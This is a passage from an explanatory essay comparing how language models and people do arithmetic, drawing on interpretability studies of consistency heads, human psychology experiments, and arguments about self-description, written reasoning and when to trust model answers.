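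Averaging had made several methods look like one. Interpretability researchers could make the same mistake, because they often average a component's effect over many prompts. If a model looked up the answers to some sums and worked out others by rotation, the average could suggest a single mechanism that the model never uses.

Adults mix methods too. Jo-Anne LeFevre and colleagues reported in 1996 that university students said they remembered the answers to about 70% of single-digit additions. For the rest, they mostly reported counting or changing the problem into an easier one, such as 9 + 6 into 10 + 5. People also seem to use parity to reject wrong answers. Krueger and Hallford found in 1984 that people tend to reject a false sum faster when it is odd and should be even, or the reverse. Two neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B also distinguish between odd and even sums. Matching parity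 doesn't confirm an answer, since 3 + 5 = 10 is wrong but has the right parity.

The adults in these studies presumably understood addition, which suggests that a system can understand a subject while using memorised answers and heuristics. The studies give less support to the claim that heuristics alone are enough for understanding, because these people also had other methods. Most adults who forget 9 + 6 can work it out again, and many can explain why 10 + 5 gives the same result.

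People may also combine their methods differently from language models. In a theory that Siegler and Jeff Shrager proposed in 1984, a child's memory links each problem to several possible answers, some more strongly than others. The child gives the answer that comes to mind if its link is strong enough, and otherwise may try to remember again before eventually counting. A language model more often adds up the contributions of several mechanisms in one forward pass, so a bad mechanism can affect the answer even when a good one is available. Yet the child's choice requires little insight, because a simple threshold for the strength of a memory is enough to make children count mainly on the harder problems.

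Mitchell agrees that people probably use both heuristics and abstract models, but doubts that people can learn as many specific rules as a language model. She suggests that people form general models because they have limited memory, speed and energy, and that similar limits might lead machines to form more abstract models. The small networks that learned modular addition offer some support for this, since weight decay helped replace their memorised answers with a compact procedure.

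### Checking an answer

Beckmann and Queloz think the important difference is that people can override their heuristics and look for a simpler principle that explains more. The first step is noticing that an answer is wrong. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) tested this step in four small language models, using sums of two single-digit numbers with results of 10 or more.

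Each prompt contained a short problem and a worked solution, such as "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples", and the model had to classify the solution as valid or invalid. The researchers paired every correct solution with a faulty one and gave credit only if the model classified both correctly. Random guessing would succeed on about 25% of pairs, and a model that classified every solution as valid would score zero.

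| Model | Only the sum is wrong ("5 + 8 = 16", then 13 apples) | The same wrong number appears twice ("5 + 8 = 16", then 16 apples) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 61% | 12% |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 99% | 3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88% | 12% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 90% | 41% |

All four models could complete the equations with 100% accuracy, but they did badly at finding errors when the same wrong number appeared twice, because they mainly checked whether the two numbers matched. The model trained specially for mathematics was the best at finding errors when the numbers differed and the worst when they matched. Someone who saw only its results for differing numbers would have concluded that it was excellent at checking sums.

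Bertolazzi and colleagues traced the check to a few attention heads, which they call consistency heads, in the lower and middle layers. One of these heads in Qwen-2.5-1.5B attends strongly from the digits of the final answer to the digits of the sum when they match. The researchers copied the attention patterns of six such heads from a prompt in which the numbers differed into a prompt in which the same error appeared twice, and the model became much better at detecting the error. They also made the copied patterns about three times as strong as normal, so the experiment shows that these heads can control the verdict, but it doesn't show how much they normally contribute.

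The models didn't use their own correct sum because it became available too late. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a linear probe could find the correct sum only in the higher layers, after the middle layers had compared the numbers. Information can't move back down to a lower layer within a forward pass. The researchers therefore added the activations from layer 22, which encoded the correct sum, to layer 1 at the next digit. Accuracy on repeated errors rose by about 81 percentage points, and accuracy when only the sum was wrong fell only slightly.

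This partly supports the motley-mix argument. A shallow check determined the verdict even though the model could compute the correct sum. But the mechanism that computed the sum finished too late to affect the verdict, rather than being outweighed by the shallow check.

However, a single forward pass is more like a person's first impression than a careful check, and people's first impressions of a sum also rely on cues such as parity. People can override a shortcut, but they often don't, even with time to think. In 2005 the economist Shane Frederick published results for three questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. In one of them, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents. One addition would reveal the mistake, because the bat would then cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The right answer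 is 5 cents. Of more than 3,400 people, mostly students, only 17% answered all three questions correctly.

Bertolazzi and colleagues studied only small models and very simple sums. If a model writes "5 + 8 = 13" before giving its verdict, even its lowest layers can use the correct sum at later positions. Written checking could therefore close the gap without any change to the activations. But Kambhampati cites two 2023 studies from his group in which models did worse when they checked their own solutions, because they rejected correct ones and accepted wrong ones. ARC-AGI-3, however, requires players to change their approach as they learn more about each game, so Astra's scores suggest that newer systems can revise their ideas, at least when the game gives them evidence of their mistakes.

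### Describing the method

Researchers can't rely on a model's description of its own method to tell whether it uses an algorithm or heuristics. Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the one in 36 + 59, but tracing showed that it estimated the sum and looked up the final digit in parallel. The model probably learned its explanation from texts that teach the school method, and learned to add by predicting the answers to sums. Training to predict text doesn't require the explanation to match the method.

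People also misreport their methods. In a study that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair furthest to the right, but when asked for their reasons, none of them mentioned its position.

Siegler and Elsbeth Stern found something similar in arithmetic in 1998. They gave German second-graders problems such as 18 + 5 − 5, where the answer is the first number. Most of the children started using this shortcut before they could report it. They answered too fast to have done the calculation but still said that they had added and subtracted.

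Still, what people say about their arithmetic can be useful evidence. In Siegler's earlier study, the times children took to answer were consistent with the methods they reported. Researchers can likewise compare a model's description with independent evidence about the mechanism. Claude's description did not match that evidence, although one sum is too little to show how often models misdescribe what they do.

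Unlike an explanation given afterwards, reasoning that a model writes before it answers can affect the answer. David Bau, who studies the internals of neural networks at Northeastern University, told Yascha Mounk in *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks* that such text gives a partial view of how the model reaches its answer but is also an output. A model may use words in a sense of its own, or mix languages, unless its developers train it to write readably. Training against biased or offensive text can also remove a bias from the written reasoning without removing it from the computation.

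*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, 2025) goes further, arguing that little evidence supports treating this text as a record of thinking, and that doing so creates false confidence and may misdirect research. The warning is about how people interpret the text, and the text can still affect the model's answer. When a model multiplies 347 by 6, writing "carry 4" can help it get the next digit right, whether or not those words describe anything that happened inside the model.

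### Trusting the answers

Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the motley mix of principled circuits and shortcuts in language models weakens the case for trusting them. People have good reason to trust someone on new problems if that person grasps a few principles that explain many cases. A model's correct answers don't show that it grasps such principles, because a principled circuit and a large set of shortcuts can give the same answers to every question anyone has tried. Even if researchers find a principled circuit, shortcuts may override it on the next question.

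Interviewers have a similar problem with people. Kambhampati gives the example of "Why are manhole covers round?", which may once have tested reasoning but now mostly shows whether a candidate has studied lists of interview questions. But we know roughly how much people can memorise. An adult who correctly adds 50 random pairs of three-digit numbers almost certainly has a method, because hardly anyone could memorise several hundred thousand sums. A model with billions of weights might be able to, so the same 50 answers are weaker evidence that it has a method.

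Correct answers can also reflect the knowledge of the person asking. If someone keeps telling a model to try again until it gets a problem right, that person is checking the answers. Kambhampati compares this to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from the people around it.

Testing can still justify a good deal of trust without any knowledge of the mechanism. Suppose a model gets 3,000 randomly chosen sums right without a mistake. If its true error rate were 0.1%, the probability of this would be

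(1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

so the true rate is probably lower still. This is just as true of a stored table or a bag of heuristics as of an algorithm, but it applies only to sums drawn in the same way from the same range. For the model that learned the shortest taxi routes in Manhattan, thousands more correct answers about ordinary routes would have given no warning that it would fail after a detour.

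Knowing the mechanism helps people decide what else to test. For example, people who know how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers have reason to try longer numbers and look for answers that are wrong by exactly ten. Its score on two-digit sums alone would give them no particular reason to expect that kind of mistake.

Another option is to verify each answer independently. Kambhampati recommends having a language model propose plans and a separate program check them. A reliable program will reject a bad plan whether the plan came from principled reasoning or from a guess. This also works for sums and formal proofs. But no program can reliably verify an essay, and Kambhampati points out that people easily mistake a language model for a good critic in such tasks. The mechanism behind a model's judgement matters most in these tasks, because users have to rely on that judgement.
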